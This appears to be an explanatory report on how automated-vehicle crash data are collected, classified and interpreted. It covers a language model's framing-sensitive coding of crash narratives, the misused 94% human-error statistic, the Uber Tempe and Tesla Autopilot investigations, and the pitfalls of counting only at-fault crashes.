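*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) partly answers a question the Cruise case can't, which is how often narratives leave things out. It compares the mix of crash types among automated vehicles, taken from the federal files, with the mix among human drivers, taken from NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every company that files, but it can't show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers.

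Most of the work went into turning filings into crashes:

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All filings on automated vehicles | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Automated system engaged | 3,253 |
| Parking lots removed | 3,031 |
| One record per incident | 2,668 |
| Exclusions based on the narrative | 2,450 |

Counting each filing as a separate crash would give a total 54% above Jang's and inflate some companies' counts more than others. Teoh and colleagues explain that Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported every Cruise crash because the order named both companies. The contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers also reported Waymo's supervised crashes, but not its driverless ones. Since June 2025, only one company has had to report each crash, unless another has materially different information.

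The last step in the table depends on the companies' own accounts. Jang removed 218 incidents in this step, 174 of them because the narrative indicated that the automated system wasn't driving at the moment of impact. Excluding those 174 crashes is reasonable in a study of automated driving, but the decision relied on a language model's reading of the operator's account.

The model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read one narrative at a time and filled in fixed categories, such as the type of crash, the severity of any injury and whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Jang then checked the answers against the form's coded fields, which the model hadn't seen. The model was right about whether the crash happened on a public road in 99.6% of the cases that could be scored, and about the type of crash in 74.4%.

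To compare driverless vehicles with human drivers, Jang used the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, the years for which police data were available. Two types of crash made up a much smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, however Jang defined a driverless vehicle and a crash worth reporting to the police. Under the main definition, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. The single-vehicle result is more secure because the coded fields identify those crashes directly and correcting the model's errors makes the difference larger. The fields can't show directly how often the model identified turning crashes correctly.

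The model did much worse when the automated vehicle had struck the other one, although Jang had instructed it to judge by the geometry of the contact and ignore fault. The contact fields showed the automated vehicle as the striking party in 26 crashes, and the model classified only seven of them that way. Overall, the automated vehicle did the striking in 10.7% of crashes according to the contact fields, but in 4.1% according to the model. Jang concludes that the operators' framing had influenced the model's classifications, and therefore used the contact fields to estimate how often automated vehicles strike others.

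The effect is easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure. The model correctly identified the striking or struck role in 86.7% of the cases Jang could score. But if the automated vehicle is the striking party in only 10.7% of crashes, answering "struck" every time would be right in 89.3% of them.

Operators' framing is a plausible explanation but perhaps not the only one. Jang's instructions define a struck vehicle as one hit by another vehicle while stationary or "lawfully-proceeding", and the latter requires a judgement about right of way, despite the instruction to ignore fault. The contact fields may also be wrong in some of the 26 cases. With so few cases, the 27% agreement is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 14% to 46%. Even at 46%, the model would miss more than half of the crashes in which the automated vehicle struck another.

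A person reading the same narratives might be harder to mislead, but nobody has run that comparison on these 26 crashes. The comparison would be worth running because reading by hand is becoming impractical. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated vehicles, more than Jang found in total for the five years to August 2026.

### Facts that the narratives leave out

Jang also looked for facts that appear in the coded fields but not in the narrative. Jang took crashes that the model had labelled as not worth reporting to the police, even though the form recorded an injury, an air bag deployment or a police agency. In nearly all of them, the narrative didn't mention that fact.

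| Fact recorded in the coded fields | Crashes | Narrative leaves it out (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Air bag deployment | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Police agency | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

The true shares could be higher. If a narrative mentioned an injury but left out an air bag deployment, the model would label the crash reportable because of the injury, and Jang's check wouldn't catch the omission.

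The companies had entered the omitted facts elsewhere on the form, so these omissions aren't concealment in the way that Cruise's was. The writer may have seen no reason to repeat those facts in the narrative. But the omissions all make a crash sound milder, and a study that bases severity on the narrative alone will undercount serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by classifying every crash with an air bag deployment in the coded fields as police-reportable, regardless of the narrative.

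Wording can change the model's label even when the facts stay the same. In another test, Jang edited 50 narratives in ways that should not have affected whether a reasonable person would call the police. The label changed in about 18% of cases, and in 14% when Jang changed only the operating company's name.

### Tows, remote staff and empty cars

The coded fields also have problems, some of which make automated vehicles look worse. For example, a tow-away is both a trigger for reporting and a common sign of a serious crash. Jang's files include 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. This is probably because a robotaxi with a misaligned sensor can't drive itself home, so the company sends a truck, whereas a human driver with a dented door drives away. If damage explained the tows, one would expect the opposite pattern,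 since the automated vehicle is usually stationary when someone else hits it.

Counting tows of the automated vehicle greatly increases the number of serious crashes. When Jang counted a crash as serious if it involved a significant injury, an air bag deployment or any tow, 243 of the 828 incidents qualified. When the only tows that counted were those of the other party's vehicle, the number fell to 119. Under the first definition, reversing crashes seemed to make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers. Under the second, no reversing crashes by automated vehicles counted as serious, because all of them had qualified only through a tow of the automated vehicle.

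Companies fill in the field for driver type differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered "remote". An analyst who selects "none" to find driverless crashes gets 456 incidents in Jang's comparison period, but 455 of them are Waymo's, so a finding about "driverless vehicles" based on that group would be about Waymo. Adding "remote" brings in 120 more crashes from other companies, for a total of 576. The choice also affects how serious the crashes look. Teoh and colleagues judged that 17% of the crashes marked "none" were definitely or possibly worth reporting to the police, compared with 37% of those marked "remote".

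The federal files don't show whether "remote" means that someone was steering the car from an office, in which case a human was arguably driving, or that someone was available to advise the software. Companies have also sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, which NHTSA says it is working with them to correct. This matters because the level determines whether there was a supervising human to blame.

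Empty vehicles make injury rates harder to compare. More than half of the driverless crashes in Jang's files involved a robotaxi with no occupants who could be injured. Among the crashes that Jang compared for severity, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, against 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it is not evidence that the software drives more gently.

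### Redactions, and the argument over the 2026 renewal

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its developer designed it for, and the narrative. The last two are among the most useful for judging fault. If a car designed only for dry roads crashes in heavy rain, for example, that suggests that the system or its operator failed. To withhold any of the narrative, a company must mark the exact words and justify the request, which NHTSA can refuse. But Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some companies had redacted the whole text.

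IIHS (2026) used that experience to propose changes when NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order. It wanted NHTSA to ban the redaction of whole narratives and give clearer guidance on other redactions, since it saw no reason to hide road names that other federal crash databases publish. It asked for a field showing the level of automation in use immediately before impact, and another to separate remote driving from remote advice. It also wanted companies to code the crash type and damage directly, because "minor damage" in a narrative sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windshield. Finally, it asked for mileage reports broken down by month and location.

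These changes would reduce the need to interpret a company's prose. The company would still have influence, because its staff would choose the codes. But a false entry in a specific field is easier to check against sensor data or a police report than a sentence that leaves something out.

Waymo supports the recommendations for more robust reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. It already publishes its driverless mileage, so that part of the proposal would burden it less than rivals that don't. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association has proposed a national data repository as part of a wider framework for the industry, but Axios reports that legislation has stalled in Congress. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, another industry group, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to report serious crashes. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments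 to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, called mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's safety work.

NHTSA considered 14 comments and left the order unchanged. It said the order exists to find defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. In response to concerns about redactions, it said federal law restricts what it can release, but that it would keep reviewing whether it could make more public. It also declined to require independent verification of reports, because this would delay them and because it already checks them against police reports, complaints and the news. These answers are fair for an agency looking for defects, but researchers who want to compare companies have no better national source than these reports for now.

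The order runs until April 2028, three years from its last amendment. The White House's Office of Management and Budget must separately approve the order's paperwork requirements, and last did so in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA asked for an "extension" in March 2026 and a "reinstatement" in May. The distinction could matter because nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. Companies kept filing, and Jang's data include crashes up to August 2026. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and has said it will reconsider the length of the 30-second window when it does.

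## Recording one cause per event: driver error and the supervising human

Unlike the federal crash form, many crash records have a field for the cause, and it often holds only one entry. A coder reads the file and picks the driver, the vehicle, the road or the weather. The method is quick, and the categories add up to 100%, which makes years easy to compare. But most crashes have several causes, so the coder needs a rule for choosing one, and different rules can produce very different totals from the same crashes.

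Suppose a council takes down a warning sign before a sharp bend. Ten drivers left the road there in the year before the removal, and 40 in the year after. A coder who always records the last thing that went wrong enters "driver error" as the cause all 50 times. Someone reading the totals could conclude that drivers had become four times worse at taking the bend, and would find no reason in the cause column to put the sign back.

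The rule skews the results even more when a human supervises an automated system. The human is there to catch the system's mistakes, so a crash often means that the system made a mistake and the human then failed to catch it. A coder who records only the last failure will assign nearly all of these crashes to the human.

### The 94% figure

The best-known statistic of this kind is that human error causes 94% of crashes. It comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, for which NHTSA sent researchers to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They collected at least 600 items of data on each crash, according to the survey's manual, but the 94% comes from a single item, the "critical reason". NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) defines this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the first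 impact. The critical reason is often the last failure in the chain. The researchers normally assigned one per crash, to a driver in 94% of crashes, a vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, with 2% unknown.

The summary warns against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late at an icy, badly designed junction, the researchers may record the late braking as the critical reason because it came last. The 2% figure for vehicles is also doubtful because the researchers examined vehicles only from the outside. They could spot a bald tyre but would probably miss an internal fault.

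Later accounts soon dropped these warnings. NHTSA's 2017 federal policy, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, introduced automation with the claim that nine in ten serious crashes "occur due to human behavior". Safe Home Alabama's summary of the policy, also titled *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, applied the 94% to fatal crashes and called human error their "root cause". The NHTSA official Jack Danielson gave Congress a similar figure that July, as Streetsblog USA reported. NHTSA's 2018 web page *Automated Vehicles for Safety* called the 94% "one critical and tragic fact" and based the case for automated vehicles on it. But the survey covered crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow and someone had called an ambulance, not only serious or fatal ones.

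Readers had made the same mistake before. Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents, traces a similar figure of 92.6% to the older Tri-Level study, whose disclaimers readers had also ignored.

In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major accidents, called for an end to the 94% claim. Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reported her argument that the claim relieved everyone else, including the Department of Transportation, of responsibility for safety. Streetsblog USA's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) reported that NHTSA removed the figure from its materials within days. The NTSB had made a similar claim in earlier testimony to the Senate, where it linked the large majority of road deaths directly to human error and then discussed the promise of automation.

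### How many crashes automation might prevent

Even if a human error was the last failure before 94% of crashes, a computer driving the car could make the same error or a new one. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) of IIHS tried to estimate how many crashes would remain. They used the survey's case files to sort the driver-related factors in each crash into five categories.

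| Driver-related factor | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving only, such as missing a hazard | 23% |
| Incapacitation, such as drunkenness or sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding, such as speeding | 41% |
| Execution, such as a clumsy swerve | 23% |
| Predicting, such as misjudging a gap | 17% |

They assumed that every vehicle on the road was automated, and that automation would prevent all the crashes in the first two rows (33%) because a computer doesn't get drunk and should see better than a person. The other 67% might still happen if the cars took the same risks as people. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that preventing those would require designers to put safety above speed and convenience. Preventing even the 33% would depend on sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction.

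The same day, PAVE (2020), a campaign group whose members include developers of automated vehicles, objected that such cars would not speed or break traffic laws, because their programmers would not let them. By PAVE's count, those two behaviours accounted for another 38% of crashes, which would raise the preventable share to about 72%.

PAVE has a point about design, because a passenger usually can't make a robotaxi speed, but its arithmetic is weaker. The 38% seems to be the sum of speeding (23%) and illegal manoeuvres (15%), which would count a crash twice if the driver was doing both. A crash that involved speeding and a clumsy swerve might also have happened at the legal speed. The two sides disagree mostly about what developers will build, and so far at least one developer has done better than the lower estimate. IIHS's 2026 study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable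 crashes per mile than human drivers, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026), although one fleet's crash rate isn't the same as the share of all crashes that automation could prevent.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, and a test driver, whom Uber called an operator, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and camera footage.

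| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
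| 1.5 | Unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer; the car is doing 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators had reported encountering them.

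Uber deliberately included the braking delay because it was worried about needless hard braking, as in the plastic-bag collision. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

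The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that, with its braking system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but in independent track tests the same model also either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

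The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided her or hit her at a lower speed. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Its cameras could have revealed the operator's habits, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos.

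The NTSB named one probable cause, the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her, and then listed contributing factors. A database with one field for the cause would probably record the operator's failure and leave out most of the contributing factors.

| What went wrong | Where the NTSB placed it | Kept in a one-field record |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was looking at her phone | Probable cause | Yes |
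| Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised operators badly and did little to keep them alert | Contributing factor | No |
| Herzberg, who had taken drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk | Contributing factor | No |
| Arizona did too little to oversee testing | Contributing factor | No |
| The software could not classify Herzberg or predict her path | Findings only | No |
| The software would not brake hard just to reduce an impact | Findings only | No |
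| Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking | Findings only | No |

The statement of cause covers the last three items only indirectly, under Uber's poor risk assessment, but many of the fixes after the crash addressed them. Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere, gradually removed the braking delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also put a second person back in the car. The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to Uber, regulators, Arizona and an association of state motor vehicle agencies, and none to operators.

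Marc Green, a human factors specialist, finds the NTSB's choice of probable cause hard to reconcile with its own evidence that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine. In *Death By Uber 4*, he suggests that the NTSB was following an old convention in accident investigation, which treats the event nearest the crash as the probable cause and earlier ones as contributing factors. That would make probable cause much like NHTSA's critical reason. The NTSB's report doesn't formally define probable cause, so this is an inference, though a plausible one. Green prefers to ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death, and by that test selects Uber and Herzberg. Someone applying Arizona's right-of-way law to the same facts would choose Herzberg alone.

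A reader who sees only "probable cause: operator distraction" is unlikely to know that the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and that federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil damages cases.

Recording one cause per event before the crash would not have warned Uber either. In the preceding 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, so Uber would have listed other drivers as the cause of most. None of the 37 entries would have revealed the software's trouble with pedestrians.

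### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and a person who had little control over it takes the blame, which leaves the reputation of the machine and its maker largely intact.

Tempe fits this description only in part. The operator could steer and brake, and she chose to use her phone although she knew she should not. But Uber had given one person a task that people do badly and had relied on her to cover for known gaps in the software, without warning her when braking was on hold.

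*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on blame, which give mixed results. Some studies found that people blame the human even when the automated system shares control or limits the human's ability to intervene. Zhai and colleagues found that people hold the human less responsible as the level of automation rises, partly because the human seems less able to control the car. Another study found that people still assign some responsibility to the occupants of a fully automated vehicle, because they expect the occupants to have foreseen the harm. Li and colleagues found that people hold manufacturers and the government more responsible when an automated vehicle causes a crash than when a human driver does. People evidently don't always blame the human most, but they may still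 hold the human partly responsible when the car is driving itself.

In their own survey, for example, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine an ambulance that drives itself, so the crew doesn't need to touch the wheel or pedals. When asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a routine trip, 21 (61.8%) chose the crew on board, eight chose the automated system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For a crash during emergency driving, 19 chose the crew. Those who chose the crew both times gave it about 8.5 out of 10 points of responsibility on average.

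The sample is tiny and comes from a profession that takes responsibility for its vehicles very seriously, so the percentages may not apply to the public. The scenario also left unclear whether the crew could have taken over. Still, many participants were prepared to accept blame even though the machine was driving.

None of this shows that trained coders share the same tendency. But a rule that selects the last failure will direct them to the supervisor even if they don't. The equivalent label in software is "user error".

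### What 956 Autopilot crashes showed together

If a Tesla on Autopilot runs into a stopped fire engine that was visible for eight seconds, the obvious cause to record is driver inattention, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system and the driver is supposed to be watching. In investigation EA22-002, NHTSA examined crashes like this as a group and concluded that the car's design contributed to them.

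The investigators reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The counts below come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver inadvertently switched off the automatic steering | 111 | 0 |
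| *Set aside:* another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| *Set aside:* not enough information | 131 | 4 |
| *Set aside:* unrelated, or Autopilot not fully in use | 81 | 7 |
| *Set aside:* test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| *Set aside:* other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The first three groups make up the 467 crashes on which NHTSA based its conclusions. The 13 fatal ones killed 14 people. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on braking, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

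Taken one at a time, these are cases of drivers who should have been watching the road, but the drivers had also met Tesla's own criteria for attention. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and found Tesla an outlier, with weak driver monitoring and a permissive system. If a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to expect too much. An investigator who looked at the 111 crashes after an accidental switch-off one at a time might also see only driver error, and not ask why so many drivers had made the same mistake.

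Attentive drivers mostly avoid visible hazards, so few of them appear in a file of crashes. The file would contain many inattentive drivers whatever system they were using, or if they were using none, so the long viewing times alone can't show that Autopilot made its drivers inattentive. The monitoring data and the comparison with other systems are better evidence for that.

NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate. Tesla receives data mainly on crashes in which air bags or similar devices deploy, and air bags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The investigation found a defect in the design but did not establish whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Investigators also set aside 165 crashes as another vehicle's fault, so the pattern they found excludes any of those in which Autopilot reacted badly to someone else's mistake.

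Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation the following April, attributed the crashes to "foreseeable misuse" that the weak controls had allowed. The phrase covers both the driver's conduct and the manufacturer's failure to plan for it, but the manufacturer's part was easy to lose. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reported that NHTSA had ruled the crashes "due to driver misuse", and only then mentioned the weak engagement system.

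On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported at least 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. A fleet of two million cars can be expected to have some crashes even if the update was good. More worryingly, when NHTSA tested the cars with the camera obscured, it found no difference in when the warnings began. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry.

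A second investigation concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires constant supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system had failed to detect that glare, dust or similar conditions were impairing its cameras, or had alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A coder recording the last failure could still write "driver did not respond" for each of these crashes.

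### Recording several factors

The alternative is to record every relevant factor separately. The Tempe crash would have separate entries for the operator's attention, classification, braking, Uber's supervision, and the roles of the pedestrian and the state. A software engineer could then search for all crashes involving a change of classification, regardless of who else had made a mistake.

NHTSA analysts have tried something similar with the federal crash reports. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) describes how a team coded 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles by type, location, movement before the crash and whether a safety driver was present. In 303 of them, one vehicle sideswiped another travelling in the same direction, and the automated vehicle was the one struck in 94% of these. If the team had recorded only a single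 cause, most would probably have been listed as the other driver's error. The additional fields show that 24% of the driverless cars struck in this way were picking up a passenger. In two of the narratives, a passenger had opened a rear door into the path of a passing vehicle. A robotaxi company could reduce such crashes by choosing better places to stop or warning passengers about traffic, even if it was not at fault.

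Recording several factors gives coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree on each of ten yes-or-no factors 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole list for only about 60% of crashes. A single field reduces disagreement because coders make only one decision and have a rule for making it. Their agreement can be misleading, though, since two coders who follow the last-failure rule will both record "driver error" for the crash at the bend with the missing sign.

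The shares of crashes involving each factor also can't simply be added together. In Mueller and colleagues' analysis, planning, execution and prediction errors appeared in 41%, 23% and 17% of crashes. Those figures sum to 81%, although only 67% of crashes remained to be explained, because many involved more than one kind of error. The shares that different measures could prevent overlap too. An attentive operator, Volvo's brakes or a decision to wait for the car to pass would each probably have saved Herzberg's life. If 100 crashes were all like hers, each measure could prevent most of them, so the shares would add up to well over 100%.

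A long list of causes can also let a company hide its own mistake among smaller ones. Coders can limit this problem by first recording facts that need little judgement, such as whether the car was moving and when it alerted the driver, and recording opinions about cause separately. An analyst who needs a single cause can still choose one afterwards and publish the rule for choosing it.

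## Counting only at-fault crashes

A company that has assigned a cause to each crash can then count only the crashes it attributes to its own vehicles. Robotaxi companies have often presented their records this way. Koopman (2024) noted in a set of slides that Waymo and Cruise both emphasised "at fault" crashes when they announced in 2023 that they had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel. This filter can make a fleet look far safer than human drivers even when it crashes more often than they do.

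### 80% lower and 25% higher

If one ignores shared fault for the moment, a vehicle is either at fault in a crash or it isn't, so:

involvement rate = at-fault rate + not-at-fault rate

In an invented city, the rates per million miles look like this.

| | At-fault rate | Not-at-fault rate | Involvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Robotaxi fleet | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
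| Fleet compared with humans | 80% lower | 130% higher | 25% higher |

The two human figures are equal because a collision between two human drivers, one of them at fault, adds one to each column. Single-vehicle crashes would raise the at-fault figure. The fleet's figures don't have to be equal, since nearly all the cars it collides with belong to someone else.

The company advertising the 80% and a critic quoting the 25% would both be telling the truth. But comparing the fleet's at-fault rate of 0.4 with the humans' involvement rate of 4.0 makes the fleet seem 90% safer, which is wrong. The mistake is easy to make because police totals usually include every driver in a crash, whoever caused it.

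*Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* (2018) counts 14 crashes involving Google's early test cars in about 2.1 million miles between 2010 and 2016. The other driver was at fault in all of them, so the test cars' at-fault rate was zero, yet they were 1.30 times as likely as human-driven cars to be in a minor crash. That comparison is biased against the test cars, because it included all their crashes but only the reported crashes of human-driven cars. But the test drivers had also prevented some crashes. In Waymo's simulations, seven more would have happened if nobody had been able to take over, all of them caused by the automated car. Adding those would raise the at-fault rate from zero to 3.3 per million miles.

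### The case for the filter

If a company counts crashes that its cars could hardly have prevented, its record will look worse in a city of careless drivers than in a city of careful ones, even if its cars drive identically in both. Its engineers can do the most about at-fault crashes. Koopman, who opposes using at-fault counts on their own, reports that supporters also argue that a robotaxi's sensors record far more about a crash than the police usually learn, which should make it easier to work out who was at fault.

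Supporters also argue that at-fault rates better predict what would happen if most cars drove themselves. Suppose the invented fleet replaced every human driver in the city and its cars still caused 0.4 crashes per million miles. Each crash would also involve a second robotaxi that wasn't at fault, so the involvement rate would be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. That is 80% below the human rate of 4.0, as the at-fault comparison suggested. The fleet's present involvement rate of 5.0 would have wrongly suggested that crashes would rise.

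The involvement rate is the better guide to the effect of the first few robotaxis in the city. Each million miles they take over from human drivers adds one crash, because the rate rises from 4.0 to 5.0 crashes per million miles. The same fleet could therefore make the roads more dangerous at first but much safer eventually.

The calculation for the all-robotaxi city assumes that the cars would cause crashes at the same rate when surrounded by one another. Koopman isn't convinced, because cars from different companies might react badly to each other's driving, and software trained to avoid blame might get better at avoiding it without reducing the total harm. Koopman also expects human drivers to remain on the road for at least another decade, and people who ride in robotaxis before then will want to know how often the cars crash in today's traffic.

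### Koopman's objections

Koopman worries most about a fleet whose cars often brake as the robotaxi did in the plastic-bag collision. The drivers behind them expect human braking, so they hit these cars more often, and passengers get hurt regardless of who is legally at fault.

The first years of testing in California provide some evidence for this. Only one of the 12 crashes reviewed in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) was the automated car's fault, but the underlying cause of most of the others was that the other driver had expected the car to behave differently. Favarò, Nader and colleagues found in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (2017) that rear-end collisions with the automated car in front were about twice as frequent as rear-end collisions among conventional cars.

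Timid driving may have a similar effect. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving software in simulation and gave it aggressive, normal and cautious settings. In 1,000 crowded scenarios, the aggressive setting crashed most, but the cautious one crashed slightly more than the normal one. The researchers think its hesitation in dense traffic provoked conflicts. Their benchmark's collision term counts only at-fault collisions, but any collision ends the run, so a car that gets hit before reaching its destination still scores zero. In a road safety statistic that drops not-at-fault crashes, getting hit would not count against the car.

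Waymo's current fleet doesn't fit Koopman's thought experiment. Waymo's safety page now compares its crashes with human benchmarks regardless of fault. By June 2026, the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions (48%) than for collisions at intersections (96%). Odd braking could be part of the reason, but even the front-to-rear rate is well below the human one. Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, so counting only at-fault crashes could remove a large part of its record if fault always went to the driver behind.

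Under this filter, a company also gets no credit for defensive driving, and Koopman expects companies to put less effort into whatever the main metric leaves out. Waymo may work on defensive driving anyway, but a rival struggling to catch up might not. In *The AV Blame Game*, Koopman recommends asking after every crash blamed on someone else whether the automated car could have done something to avoid it. If that response would be useful in general, Koopman recommends adding it to the software, even when the law doesn't require it.

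Fault can also be shared. Koopman describes a robotaxi that turned in front of a speeding oncoming car, which hit it side-on, injuring one person in each vehicle. The company called the other driver "at most fault" and did not count the crash against itself, even though the robotaxi had also made a bad turn. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that nearly all the events it covers, including the eight most severe, involved a violation or other error by a human road user. That doesn't rule out a mistake by the automated car in the same event.

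The company usually has the best data for judging who was at fault, and the strongest interest in the answer. Koopman sees little to balance this when the victim is a pedestrian with moderate injuries and no insurer to argue the case. Too little money may be at stake to attract a lawyer, and a robotaxi company's terms may push some victims into arbitration.

Courts can do better at deciding fault, but they are slow, and the delay matters most for a fleet growing quickly. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in its first year and 30 million in its second, and causes 0.4 crashes per million miles throughout. That makes four at-fault crashes in the first year and 12 in the second. If courts take a year to decide, only the first four have a finding of fault by the end of the second year. Dividing four by 40 million miles gives 0.1 crashes per million miles, a quarter of the true rate. The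 calculated rate would stay too low as long as the fleet kept growing.

Koopman proposes publishing both measures. The main one would be harm per mile regardless of cause, and a separate at-fault measure could show whether robotaxis had reduced crashes or only shifted the blame to human drivers. Koopman wants independent reviewers, published rules for dividing shared fault, and a way to handle settlements and pending court cases before anyone relies on the at-fault measure. No such system exists yet. A company could at least publish its not-at-fault crashes and undecided cases alongside its at-fault ones, so that readers could calculate the total.

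### Two robotaxis and one towed pickup

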